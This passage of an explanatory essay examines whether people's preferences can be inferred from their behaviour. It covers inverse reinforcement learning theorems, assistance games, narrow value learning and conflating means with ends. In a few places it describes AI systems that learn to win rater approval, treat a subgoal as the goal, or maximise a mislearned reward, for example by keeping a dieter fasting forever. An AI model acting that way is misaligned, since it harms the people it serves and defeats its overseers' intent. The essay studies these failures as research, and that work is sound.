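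Weaker assumptions about the planner leave more possible answers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) examines an agent that is still learning how to act well. If the learner assumes only that the agent's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn the agent's preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing more. For example, a dieter who gradually settles on apples would show that apples are their first choice, but not whether they prefer biscuits to eating nothing. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality instead, it can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state.

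A researcher can narrow the set of answers by assuming more about people, but the stronger assumption is less believable and so harder to defend. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational agent would have to know the exact value of every action, which people don't.

### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

For many purposes, it doesn't matter which reward function in the set is correct. This is the idea behind ambiguity tolerance, which Skalse and colleagues set out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) the answer that some use of the reward function needs. The use tolerates the ambiguity if, for any two reward functions,

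f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Every reward function consistent with the data must give the same answer. Rewards A and B meet this requirement for only some uses.

| Use | Answer under Reward A | Answer under Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the dieter in this kitchen | Bare 80% of the time | Bare 80% of the time |
| Find the best policy for this kitchen | Always choose bare | Always choose bare |
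| Predict the effect of a bonus of 1 for choosing bare | Bare 92% of the time | Bare 92% of the time |
| Predict a dieter with a discount factor of 0.5 | Bare 80% of the time | Bare 7% of the time |
| Plan for a flat where a flatmate empties the cupboard every night | Always choose bare | Always choose stocked |

Imitation is the easiest case, since every reward function in the set produces the same behaviour. The flat is harder because the choice no longer affects tomorrow's cupboard. In the original kitchen, Reward B gave a high score for stocking a bare cupboard, but the low value of having a stocked one the next day offset it. Nothing offsets that score in the flat, so an assistant using Reward B would order biscuits every day.

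New conditions are not always dangerous. The bonus, for example, adds the same known amount to both reward functions and leaves the kitchen unchanged, so the two functions still differ only by shaping. Economists have studied such cases, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that data can determine some predictions about unobserved conditions even when the rewards remain undetermined. A designer can therefore keep using IRL for those predictions without claiming that it has found the true reward function.

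Where the learner gets its data also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) considers rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as sweetness and price. A learner can find out how much a feature matters only if the available choices differ in it. If every snack in the kitchen is equally sweet, even unlimited feedback there won't show how much the dieter cares about sweetness, and the learner may go wrong in a shop where sweetness varies. Learning in a shop where all the features vary would work for both places.

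Even a narrower goal may be unachievable. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers games in which one player responds to another. It looks for a reward function that leads to nearly the same best responses as the responding player's own, rather than trying to recover that exact function. Such an approximation is enough to predict how the player will react, but in some cases observing one fixed pair of policies doesn't provide enough information to find even that.

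All these results depend on the assumed planner. If the dieter really wants biscuits but acts against that desire, the true reward function isn't in the set. The uses in the table that only predict the dieter's behavior may still succeed, but a plan meant to serve the dieter could work against what the dieter wants.

### What behaviour still contributes

A critic could accept all of this and still doubt that IRL is worth keeping. If behaviour is evidence of what people want only once designers have added normative assumptions, perhaps those assumptions determine the ethical conclusions and the data add nothing of substance.

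Armstrong's exchange with his reader makes this worry more specific. The reader had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself. He argued that this example alone ruled out a reward function on which he always does the opposite of what he wants. He then proposed collecting many such examples, penalising complicated answers and using machine learning to find the best-scoring pair. Armstrong agreed that a few obvious constraints rule out many reward functions, including the degenerate ones in his post. But he thought far too many would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to writing the sensible reward function by hand.

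The reader's score had another problem, because it favoured any reward function that rated whatever the person did highly. That brings back the greedy explanation, in which the dieter chooses perfectly and wants a biscuit at home. Penalising complexity might limit this, but it wouldn't identify which of the dieter's actions were mistakes.

The best reply to the critic is that a short assumption can apply to a great deal of behaviour. Suppose the assistant's designers assume, in one sentence, that choices in the shop show what a person wants and choices beside an open tin do not. The shopping record might then let the assistant rank 200 products for this dieter, a ranking that takes about 1,245 bits to write down. The same assumption would produce a different ranking from a neighbour's shopping. The designers decide which behaviour counts as evidence, but they don't have to know what either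 person likes.

Counting bits doesn't settle everything, though. If the designers had assumed that choices in the kitchen reveal preferences and choices in the shop don't, the same record would show that the dieter wants biscuits. That assumption takes only one bit, but it affects the conclusion about biscuits more than all the other bits combined, and it comes from the designers. Armstrong warns that programmers who correct an error in a value-learning system often put in their own preferences.

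*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that more data of the same kind can't correct a bad choice when two possible worlds would produce the same archive of past observations but call for different actions. Any method will then be wrong at least half the time in one of those worlds. This limit applies only when the archive lacks the information that would separate the two worlds, so it doesn't make learning preferences impossible.

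The assistant's designers could therefore work out the dieter's preferences under both assumptions and compare the results. If the preferences inferred from the shop and the kitchen match for tea and vegetables, the assistant can order them. They differ for biscuits, so the assistant can ask. It will have to interpret the answer, since a dieter who says "no biscuits" may be embarrassed, but only for a few products, not the whole shopping list.

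This is harder when the disagreement is about the discount factor or some other number in the planner. The designers would then have to consider a range of values, and Skalse and Abate's theorems on misspecification imply that even a very narrow range can leave opposite reward functions possible. The narrowed claim is still true, but the set of possible reward functions may be too large to help the dieter unless the designers can also rule out the extreme ones. Armstrong guesses that a few assumptions will be enough, though more than some optimists believe. He also wrote that nobody had yet defined those assumptions in enough detail to make IRL work.

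## The case that the theorems are true but do not touch what alignment needs

Some people doubt that anyone has to define these assumptions, since we work out what others want every day without a definition. Others think an AI system can serve people well without working out their values. Both groups can accept Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, but they deny that it prevents us from building a safe and helpful machine.

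### Are the missing assumptions cheap?

A friend who sees a dieter eat a biscuit and look annoyed afterwards will probably guess correctly what the dieter wants. One of Armstrong's readers thought programmers could turn this kind of common sense into constraints on a learner. Armstrong had shown that one such constraint, a preference for simple explanations, doesn't work. To this reader, Armstrong's pessimism sounded like "0 didn't solve our equation therefore the solution must be very hard".

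The reader is right that the failure of simplicity doesn't count against other constraints. But nobody can test a constraint on wants the way they can test a number by putting it into the equation, because two constraints may both fit everything the dieter does and still lead to opposite conclusions about the dieter. The only check left is whether a conclusion seems right to people, who judge it by their own assumptions.

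Armstrong agrees that people usually judge one another well, and he thinks this is because evolution has given them very similar assumptions about wants and mistakes. Compared with a random agent trying to interpret another random agent, humans are essentially all the same. Programmers can therefore rely on their own assumptions to a large extent, and they may have no other option until someone solves the general problem. He worries that they won't notice they are doing it.

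Armstrong gives the example of a social media company that wants less clickbait in its feeds. The programmers pick some examples, train a neural network to recognise how people engage with them, label the posts it finds and retrain it. They may also look inside the network and remove accidental features, as they would if a network for recognising dumbbells had learned to look for arms. Armstrong thinks this could work. But clickbait is roughly something people are likely to click on and wouldn't really want to see, so whoever labels a post as clickbait is judging which clicks reflect what people want and which are mistakes. The programmers make the same kind of judgment when they audit the results and when they decide that a feature is accidental. They have no definition of clickbait as objective as the one people use to label photographs of dogs.

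Armstrong sees these assumptions as a collection of evolutionary makeshifts with no single idea behind them, so he expects that a system will go wrong when it extends them to unfamiliar cases, and that its programmers will have to patch it with more assumptions. He also expects trouble when programmers and users make different assumptions. The assumptions therefore take little work to supply when the cases are familiar and the programmers resemble the users. A grocery assistant for people much like its programmers meets both conditions, but a system that plans a city in a country its programmers have never visited may meet neither.

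### What language models may already know

Language models have given this argument a new form. Human text, from novels to advice columns, is full of remarks about what people want and where they go wrong. A model that predicts such text well has presumably picked up much of what people assume about one another, without its developers having to write any of it down. Developers already rely on this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers write principles in ordinary language and leave the model to interpret them.

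Theorem 1 still applies to text, because a dieter's remark such as "I wish I hadn't eaten that" is only more behaviour. Developers have to assume that what people say about their wants is mostly true. But that assumption can be stated in one sentence, and an enormous amount of text then fills in the details. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a sensible explanation of the dieter's actions needs information about human judges that those actions don't provide, and the text contains that information.

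Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) build an assistant this way in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. When a user makes an ambiguous request, a language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation. It also predicts how a user with each intention would answer a question, and estimates how well each possible response would serve that user. The language model's predictions about people take the place of a hand-written planner.

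Edelman and colleagues doubt that such guesses are dependable. In their example, a student asks a system told to "be helpful to users" for the answers to a take-home exam. The system might give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They argue that it will match patterns from its training, with no guarantee of choosing the same way next time, and that nobody can verify what it has inferred about helpfulness. But teachers might also disagree about the exam, so some of the inconsistency may come from the instruction rather than a failure to understand people.

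A more basic objection is that predicting people's judgements differs from adopting them. A model that can predict that friends would call the four o'clock biscuit a lapse can also predict which advertisement would cause the lapse, so both a helpful assistant and a biscuit company could use it. To build the assistant, developers must train the system to act on the judgements it predicts, but the training may teach it to act on something else, such as whatever wins a rater's approval. The text also records the assumptions of salesmen and propagandists, which a good predictor will reproduce just as well, so somebody has to choose whose assumptions the system acts on.

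Experiments can test whether the models' judgements are good. If they are, most of the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann identified would become much smaller. Developers would still face the problem Lutz raised of getting a machine to act on its moral knowledge.

### Learning less than a person's values

The theorems matter less if alignment doesn't require a person's full values. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two extremes of learning what someone wants. An ambitious learner works out preferences about the very long term. It could go on pursuing them after the person died or, if humanity disappeared tomorrow, rebuild the kind of civilisation we would want. A narrow learner works out that the person is trying to arrange an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones.

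Christiano thinks the ambitious project is very hard, partly because he doubts that he wants any single thing in many of the cases it would have to settle, such as how to weigh his own welfare against other people's. But he also sees why people doubt that the narrow project is enough, since clever machines will be able to make much better long-term plans than ours, and we will want to use them.

Christiano answers that some of people's nearer goals are far-reaching, such as staying in control of their AI systems, gaining resources, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. A machine that had learned these goals robustly could use all its ingenuity to pursue them and leave people in control of the results. It could also help people reach their own conclusions about what matters by removing errors that they would recognise as errors. He expects effective narrow learning to make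 even superintelligent systems significantly easier to control, but says that researchers don't yet understand the relationship very well.

In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah defines a narrow learner by its behaviour, as one that does what we want in some limited domain but isn't expected to cope with novel circumstances. Plain imitation counts, and so does learning from people's comparisons of different behaviours, which can lead to better-than-human results because people can often judge a performance they couldn't match. Shah points out that nearly all IRL research has had such narrow aims.

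Plain imitation avoids the theorem. So does a rule such as "order whatever the dieter asked for most recently", because anyone can observe what the dieter asked for. But the imitator copies the dieter's lapses, and an assistant following the rule buys biscuits when the dieter asks for them at four o'clock, even if the dieter told it that morning not to.

Even a small improvement on imitation requires an assumption about the planner. A comment below Shah's post gives the example of a person who does X half the time and Y half the time, and a machine that can predict the details of X but not of Y. If the machine imitates the person, it will attempt Y half the time and do something crazy. If it uses IRL, it can infer that X must be fairly rewarding, because otherwise the person wouldn't do it, and stick to X. This is sensible, but it assumes that what people do regularly is worth doing, which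 may be false if X is eating biscuits.

Christiano's narrow learner needs a similar assumption to distinguish a subgoal from a mistake. He would have it correct only mistakes that the person could recognise as mistakes. This is a normative assumption, though an easy one to accept. Shah concedes that any method that scales to human intelligence will have to infer preferences, though perhaps implicitly.

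Giving the assistant a narrow role does limit the harm its ignorance can do, because the regret bound is half the gap between the best and worst results it can bring about. If it controls only the groceries and that gap is 2 units, it risks a regret of at least 1. If it also controls the dieter's savings and medical care and the gap is 2,000, it risks at least 1,000. Keeping the assistant to groceries therefore keeps the risk small, as long as it can't affect anything else.

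Shah rejects a once-popular argument that narrow learning could never be enough. The argument held that a superintelligent machine must act as if it maximised some utility function, since otherwise others could exploit it. People could then influence it only by getting that function right, and a slight error might be disastrous. Shah replies that every behaviour maximises some utility function, so the premise has no consequences for the machines people will actually build. His reply relies on a close relative of Theorem 1. Because every behaviour fits some reward function, it is hard to infer what people value, but for the same reason nobody can show by mathematics alone that a machine needs our values in the form of a function to maximise. Shah accepts that people may choose to build goal-directed machines anyway, and that the old worries would then return.

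### Machines that stay uncertain and ask

An assistant that plays an assistance game doesn't have to settle what a person wants before it acts. Researchers also call these games cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the name under which they appear in Skalse's agenda. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssistanceZero*, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function,

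R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the assistant's, and θ stands for whatever the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these as it watches. Its reward depends on what the person really wants, not on how pleased they seem, so it has a reason to ask when it is unsure and no reason to fake success.

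Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turn this into a rule for conversation. Their assistant asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its next action by more than the penalty for asking. Suppose the grocery assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the dieter wants biscuits this week. The right order is worth 1, the wrong one −1, and the penalty for asking is 0.1. Ordering biscuits straight away is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Whether asking is better depends on what the assistant assumes about the answer.

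| Assumption about the dieter's answer | Expected result of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | 0.9 | Ask |
| True seven times in ten | 0.3 | Ask |
| Equally likely to be true or false | 0.1 | Order without asking |

The assistant revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new probability of θ ∝ old probability of θ × π_H(a_H | s, θ).

Here π_H gives the probability that a person who wants θ takes each action. It is the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's planner, except that it allows for chance. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a paper on these games, notes that how the machine's beliefs change depends on the person's entire policy, since the policy determines how likely each observed action was.

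In the last row of the table, the assistant has no idea how answers relate to wants, so it would learn nothing from asking and doesn't ask. An assistant with the wrong idea does worse. If the dieter is embarrassed and always says the opposite of the truth, an assistant that expects honesty will get −1.1 every week and have no reason to doubt the answers. Corrections raise the same difficulty, since the dieter may say "take the biscuits off the order" to lose weight or because a guest is present. So assistance games don't avoid the theorem, but they do let a machine keep collecting evidence and act cautiously where the evidence runs out.

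Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments show how much depends on the planner. Their assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft without knowing which house a player has in mind. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier work had fewer than 20 possible goals. The researchers tried several models of the human player. One nearly Boltzmann-rational model finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. It also predicted people's next actions poorly. Models trained on 18 recorded sessions with five people predicted much better, and the best assistants combined such a model with some planning.

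Players needed significantly fewer actions to build a house with the resulting assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. It also responded sensibly to corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one surplus block, it broke the rest.

However, the researchers knew θ for every action they recorded, because they had assigned each player a house and displayed its blueprint on the screen. This let them learn the planner from examples. A value learner can't do the same for the dieter, because nobody has a specification of what the dieter wants.

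*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, published by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues in July 2026, gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for repeated assistance games. The benchmark is about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the total amount by which the person and assistant's joint earnings fall short of this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

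Their assistant never sees θ, but it does see the reward after every round, so it doesn't have to infer from anyone's behaviour whether it did well. A real grocery assistant would see only what the dieter said or did about the order, and would have to interpret that. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, and it doesn't cover preferences that change in response to earlier rounds, such as those of a dieter who acquires a taste for whatever the assistant buys.

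Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their assistant on household tasks in September 2026. The assistant satisfied between 56 and 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a system fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that system. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. But the user was a language model whose instructions included the true intention. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes another way to teach models to ask, which also relies on a simulated user with access to the intention. These tests are useful for checking whether a machine can put good questions to someone with a definite wish, but the dieter, who wants both to lose weight and to eat a biscuit, is a harder case.

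Edelman and colleagues argue that if the machine has no criteria for an adequate answer, asking for clarification only defers the problem. Somebody also has to choose the questions. To find out whether a person values integrity, for example, one has to ask about choices such as the one between truth and kindness, and picking those choices already requires some idea of what integrity is. Tan Zhi-Xuan co-wrote both this criticism and the paper on when assistants should ask, so one can hold the criticism and still think asking is worthwhile.

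### Norms, roles and reasons in place of preferences

Edelman and colleagues would go further and stop treating preferences as the target. Smart and colleagues trace this view to a 2024 critique by Zhi-Xuan and others of what they call the preferentist approach. Its proponents hold that preferences adequately represent people's values, that rationality means satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that matching AI systems to preference data makes them safe. In their survey, Smart and colleagues found that 82 per cent of papers used preferences as a stand-in for values and 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. They collected the papers by following citations of four well-known works, mostly about learning from human feedback, so the figures describe that line of research better than the whole field.

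One complaint is that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons for it. Edelman and colleagues point out that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Economists have tried to filter out distorted choices, such as those made under addiction. But the preferences themselves don't settle which conditions distort a choice, so somebody has to decide, as Armstrong and Mindermann would agree.

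Edelman and colleagues propose "thick" models of value, which specify in advance what kind of thing can count as a value. In one example, a language model interviews people about how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The language model asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether the reply is kind or supportive, and counts these criteria as values only if they matter as more than a means to something else. Asking which advice people preferred would reveal disagreement, and asking for their principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life".

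A system can learn more from such an interview than from a record of missing biscuits, but the theorem still applies even if R is a list of values with reasons attached, because a planner can ignore the list and still produce every answer in the interview. To exclude such planners, the researchers need their rule about what counts as a value and the assumption that people describe their criteria more or less honestly. Edelman and colleagues favour stating such commitments openly, so their proposal has much in common with Armstrong's agenda. They describe thick models as still mostly theoretical.

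Norms may offer a better way to avoid the theorem, because they are public. Abram Demski argues in *Learning Normativity* that norms come from complex negotiation between people, so we needn't think of them as the result of maximising some set of values. Roles work similarly. Edelman and colleagues note that people often decide what to do by asking what is appropriate for someone in their position. A household assistant could learn that people in its role don't read their employer's letters or throw away the food, without forming any view about what the employer wants from life.

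Shah thinks learning what not to do might be enough to avoid catastrophe while people keep improving AI systems. He suggests a machine could learn some norms from the state of a room. If the carpet is clean, for instance, there is probably a norm against walking on it in muddy shoes.

But a machine that only watches people can't tell a norm from a habit. If most drivers on a road do 110 kilometres an hour, there may be a norm of 100 that most of them break, a norm of 110 that most of them keep, or no norm, just a shared liking for that speed. The machine could watch whom people blame, but then it has to assume that blame means someone has broken a norm, much as Armstrong assumed that blushing means regret. That assumption is easier to defend than one about someone's private wishes, since communities write down many of their norms and argue about them openly, and anyone a machine has wronged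 can object.

A machine pursuing a goal may also find a harmful way to reach it that no norm yet forbids. Shah considers this very likely if developers set the norms once and never change them, but thinks it might be avoidable if the norms change as fast as the world does.

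## Whether the errors the proofs allow occur in practice

The theorems show that a learner with a slightly wrong behavioural model can infer a terrible reward function, but not how often this happens. People who want to keep inverse reinforcement learning can hope that nobody has the strange reward functions in the proofs, or that no sensible algorithm would return them. Either hope alone offers little reassurance, and the two together offer more only if someone knows enough about what people want to decide which reward functions are strange.

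Experiments can fill part of this gap. Most have used simulated people whose wants the researchers chose. In these tests, some large errors about people made the results only slightly worse, while some ordinary errors made them almost useless.

### Sensible learners and ordinary people

An algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to pick one answer over others that fit the data equally well. For example, it may pick a reward function with small values over one with enormous values. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness covers even answers that no algorithm would pick, so in their appendices they redo the analysis for a learner with a fixed rule for choosing among the answers that fit.

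The results hardly change, because the learner must still give one answer for people who act alike but want different things. When it has to rank every policy correctly, no rule for choosing that answer helps. When it only has to come close, it can pick an answer halfway between the candidates, but this at best halves the worst error that ambiguity causes. It rarely helps, because the ambiguity in most of the cases studied is either zero or very large.

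Ordinary wants don't rule out these errors either, since most of the negative results hold for every true reward function. Whatever a dieter wants, some reward function explains the same behaviour but would mislead an assistant that assumes the wrong discount factor, as in the cupboard example.

Skalse and Abate name one exception, the theorem that people with opposite wants can behave almost identically. Its proof uses people who care about almost nothing, so a designer might try to rule such people out. For a Boltzmann-rational dieter, this would mean assuming that the part of the reward that affects behaviour is neither tiny nor huge. If it is huge, a dieter who likes biscuits best eats nothing else, and the learner can't infer whether they prefer an apple to eating nothing.

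When the discount factor is wrong, every learner would misjudge at least one person, and for every person there is at least one learner that would misjudge them. It doesn't follow that a sensible learner would misjudge an ordinary person, because the errors could all occur in other pairings of learner and person.

### Ruling out strange reward functions

Skalse and Abate also consider the case where the person's true reward function and the learner's answer both belong to the same limited set. Robustness still holds under any such limit, and some of the negative results no longer apply.

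The reward function described earlier gives 1,001 for a morning delivery of vegetables and −999 for an afternoon one, so it depends on what happens after the order is placed. If rewards can depend only on the situation and the action, placing the order has a single reward. Nobody can then have that function, no learner can return it, and the proof that slightly wrong odds are dangerous no longer works.

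The proof about discount factors fails if each reward function rewards only one transition between states, because no two such functions differ by shaping. But this restriction rules out the dieter's reward function in the cupboard example, which gives a reward of 1 both for emptying a stocked cupboard and for keeping an empty one empty.

A milder limit would work for this dieter. Suppose only tomorrow's cupboard matters, and a bare one is worth r while a stocked one is worth 0. The dieter can choose either cupboard every evening, so today's choice doesn't affect later options, and the dieter just compares r with 0 whatever the discount factor. A learner that wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will still infer r correctly. But this limit excludes a dieter who finds clearing the cupboard a chore, and a learner that relied on the limit would have to explain that dieter's reluctance in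 some other way.

Skalse and Abate warn that limiting the set of reward functions helps only if the true one is in it. Avoiding one proof also doesn't establish that a model is robust. If the Boltzmann model has to rank every policy correctly, a wrong β is in general the only harmless error. Within a limited set, wrong odds are then harmless only if they affect behaviour exactly as a different β would. Skalse and Abate conclude that the overall picture stays mostly the same.

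They also sketch a version with probabilities. Suppose 95 per cent of people have reward functions in some set, such as the set of simple reward functions or the set of sparse ones, which are zero nearly everywhere. If the behavioural model is robust within that set, and the learner picks an answer from it whenever one fits, the learner will be close to the truth for at least 95 per cent of people.

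Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against simplicity doesn't apply directly to this learner, because it already has a behavioural model and uses simplicity only to choose between reward functions. But someone still has to establish whether people's wants are simple or sparse. Behaviour in one environment can't settle this, because a sparse reward function and a heavily shaped version of it predict the same actions.

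### Treating means as ends

The potentials in these proofs may be too extreme to worry about, but a much more ordinary error can do similar damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. The person may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them to stay healthy. If the reason is health, an assistant that understood this would look for healthier ice cream, but one that assumed the person enjoyed vegetables would cook more of them.

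Their example with three states shows how badly this can go, and a medical test can illustrate it. Suppose the dieter is waiting for a test, with a 1 per cent chance each day that a slot comes up. When one does, the dieter must fast for a day, which has a reward of −1. The test has a reward of 100, and afterwards the wait for the next one begins. An assistant can either end the fast so that the test goes ahead, or extend it for another day.

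Fasting has a negative reward but a high value, because the test comes next. In the long run, being at the fast is worth about 97 more than still waiting. Marklund and colleagues say that a learner conflates the two if, apart from a choice of units, it infers

learned reward = (1 − m) × true reward + m × value,

where m is the degree of conflation. If m is 3 per cent, the learned reward for a day of fasting is about 1.94 instead of −1, while the rewards for waiting and for the test hardly change.

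| What the assistant does | Average learned reward per day | Average true reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ends each fast so that the test goes ahead | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Extends the fast for ever | 1.94 | −1 |

An assistant that maximises the learned reward therefore keeps the dieter fasting for ever, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, this happens whenever m is above about 2 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove that it also happens for any fixed degree of conflation, however small, if the final reward is large enough and the chances to earn it are rare enough.

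Unlike potential shaping, conflation never cancels the reward for getting closer to a goal, so the agent can collect it every day by staying where it is.

Avoiding IRL doesn't by itself prevent this kind of error, which can also arise from a standard method of learning from comparisons. Suppose people compare single steps and judge each one partly by where it leads, while the learner assumes they judge only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data covering all the states, the learner infers each state's value instead of its reward. In the medical example, the assistant would then extend the fast even if the test were worth only slightly more than 1.

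Marklund and colleagues also give examples from real programs. In 2018, Ibarz and others trained agents to play Atari games with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung. In Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him.

These are small failures in old games. Marklund and colleagues admit that their theorem on slight conflation covers only their three-state example, and they doubt that a reward function learned in a real setting would be an exact mixture of reward and value. A developer who saw an assistant extending a fast would presumably fix it, but Marklund and colleagues worry that the assistant would then find another means to treat as an end.

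### How hard the machine optimises

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) assumes that developers can guarantee that a machine's values match human values in nearly every state of the world. In one example, a machine controls two railway switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning only one (depending on which), and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The machine could match these values for the other three outcomes and still give the crash a value of 1.

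In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a machine like this can pass whenever the developers allow even one disagreement. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and the developers would have to check the value of every one to rule such a machine out. If states vary continuously, only perfect agreement is strict enough, because a machine's values can match human values except for a spike at the worst state, thin enough to pass any looser test.

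Having all the right goals may not be enough either. Cross and colleagues describe a machine that runs a restaurant with two goals, serving more meals and satisfying customers. If it weighs these differently from the owners, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and neglect satisfaction entirely. Their theorem shows that the damage is limited, since the machine will at least reach a point where it can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. Whether that is tolerable depends on the available options.

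Cross and colleagues stress that they show only that such machines are possible, and they call the spike "not particularly natural". Estimating how likely disaster is would require a probability for each set of values that training might produce. They note that a preference for simple functions could make any set of values look likely or unlikely, depending on the programming language used to measure simplicity, a difficulty Armstrong and Mindermann also faced.

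How good a machine's choices are depends heavily on the pattern of its errors. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, the best is worth 0.9, and the machine is wrong about the value of one outcome in a thousand. If it gives each of those thousand outcomes a random value between 0 and 1, it will rate about 100 of them above 0.9, so the outcome it rates highest will almost certainly be one it is wrong about. But if it is wrong about every outcome by no more than 0.01, the outcome it rates highest will be at most 0.02 worse than the best.

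How hard the machine optimises also matters. Cross and colleagues suggest designs such as quantilisers, which choose at random from the best-rated share of the options. The top 1 per cent of the million outcomes contains 10,000, of which at most about 1,000 have wrong values. A quantiliser choosing from that group therefore has at most about a 10 per cent chance of picking a wrongly valued outcome, while the maximiser is nearly certain to pick one.

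### Temptation, false beliefs and short records

Errors from leaving something out of the behavioural model can occur without a spike or an enormous potential. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that infers a person's tastes, beliefs and self-control together. In their example, one agent sets out for a vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop it passes on the way. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

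The learner infers that the first agent either chooses very randomly or gave in to temptation. If it gave in to temptation, it must prefer the café to donuts, but weakly enough that a donut close at hand could still tempt it. If the learner doesn't assume that the agent knows which places are open, it also considers explanations in which the agent has false beliefs.

Evans and colleagues then showed the learner three trips, two ending in donuts and one at the café. It assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred a preference for donuts, since the agent had chosen them more often.

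They asked 50 people about the same trips, and 54 per cent thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this doesn't rule out an even split. The other experiments gave clearer support. In one, 120 people saw similar trips and had reason to think the agent liked the café. They rated temptation, or the wish to avoid it, as the best explanation.

Agreement with people is a questionable standard, though, because the people were guessing too. Evans and colleagues said the field needed an alternative.

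In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans showed how a learner can go wrong if it ignores weakness of will. Someone has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. After six days, a learner that allows only for random mistakes assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person finishes it, the learner's estimate returns roughly to where it began, because the learner now treats the whole sequence as random mistakes. A learner that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

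Missing information causes similar errors. If someone walks to a café that has closed, a learner that assumes they knew it was closed may conclude that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the learner may conclude that they enjoy resetting it.

The data that companies collect makes people's long-term aims hard to see. Steinhardt and Evans point out that short snapshots of many people are much more common than long records of one person. If half of the baskets in a day's shopping data contain biscuits, half the customers may always buy them, or every customer may buy them every other time. Even long records of online activity have gaps. They may show a student reading course notes every night but not the exam that explains why.

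Predicting a person's behavior better doesn't necessarily mean having a more accurate account of what they want. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A learner that infers the right goal but gets a few details wrong may predict fewer, and choosing the better predictor would then mean choosing the wrong account.

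Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that a learner that understood the goal would predict the details of the work better, but they point to the history of language modelling. Researchers expected models built on grammatical structure to predict text better than models that treated it as a simple sequence of words, but the simple models predicted it better.

### Learning the planner from examples

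If designers can't list everyone's biases, they might let a program learn them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using a neural network as the planner. They trained it on 12 kinds of simulated agent moving through random 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each kind also had a version that made random mistakes.

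The researchers scored each method by the share of the maximum reward that an optimal agent would collect if it acted on the inferred rewards. The network reached 90 per cent on average when it was first trained on 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards. It reached 86 per cent without known rewards, provided that it was first trained to imitate a perfectly rational agent. Networks that used a fixed model did worse, reaching 80 per cent with Boltzmann rationality and 67 per cent with perfect rationality.

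Without known rewards or a rational starting point, the network's score fell to 2.6 per cent. Yet this version predicted the agents' moves in new grids best. For the perfectly rational agent, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started from rationality. Shah and colleagues had expected trouble because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The result appears to be a practical case of the error the theorem allows, since the network predicted the agents well but learned almost nothing about their rewards.

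They also tested an exact planning program that assumed near-perfect rationality and learned nothing about biases. The table compares it with the network that was given known rewards.

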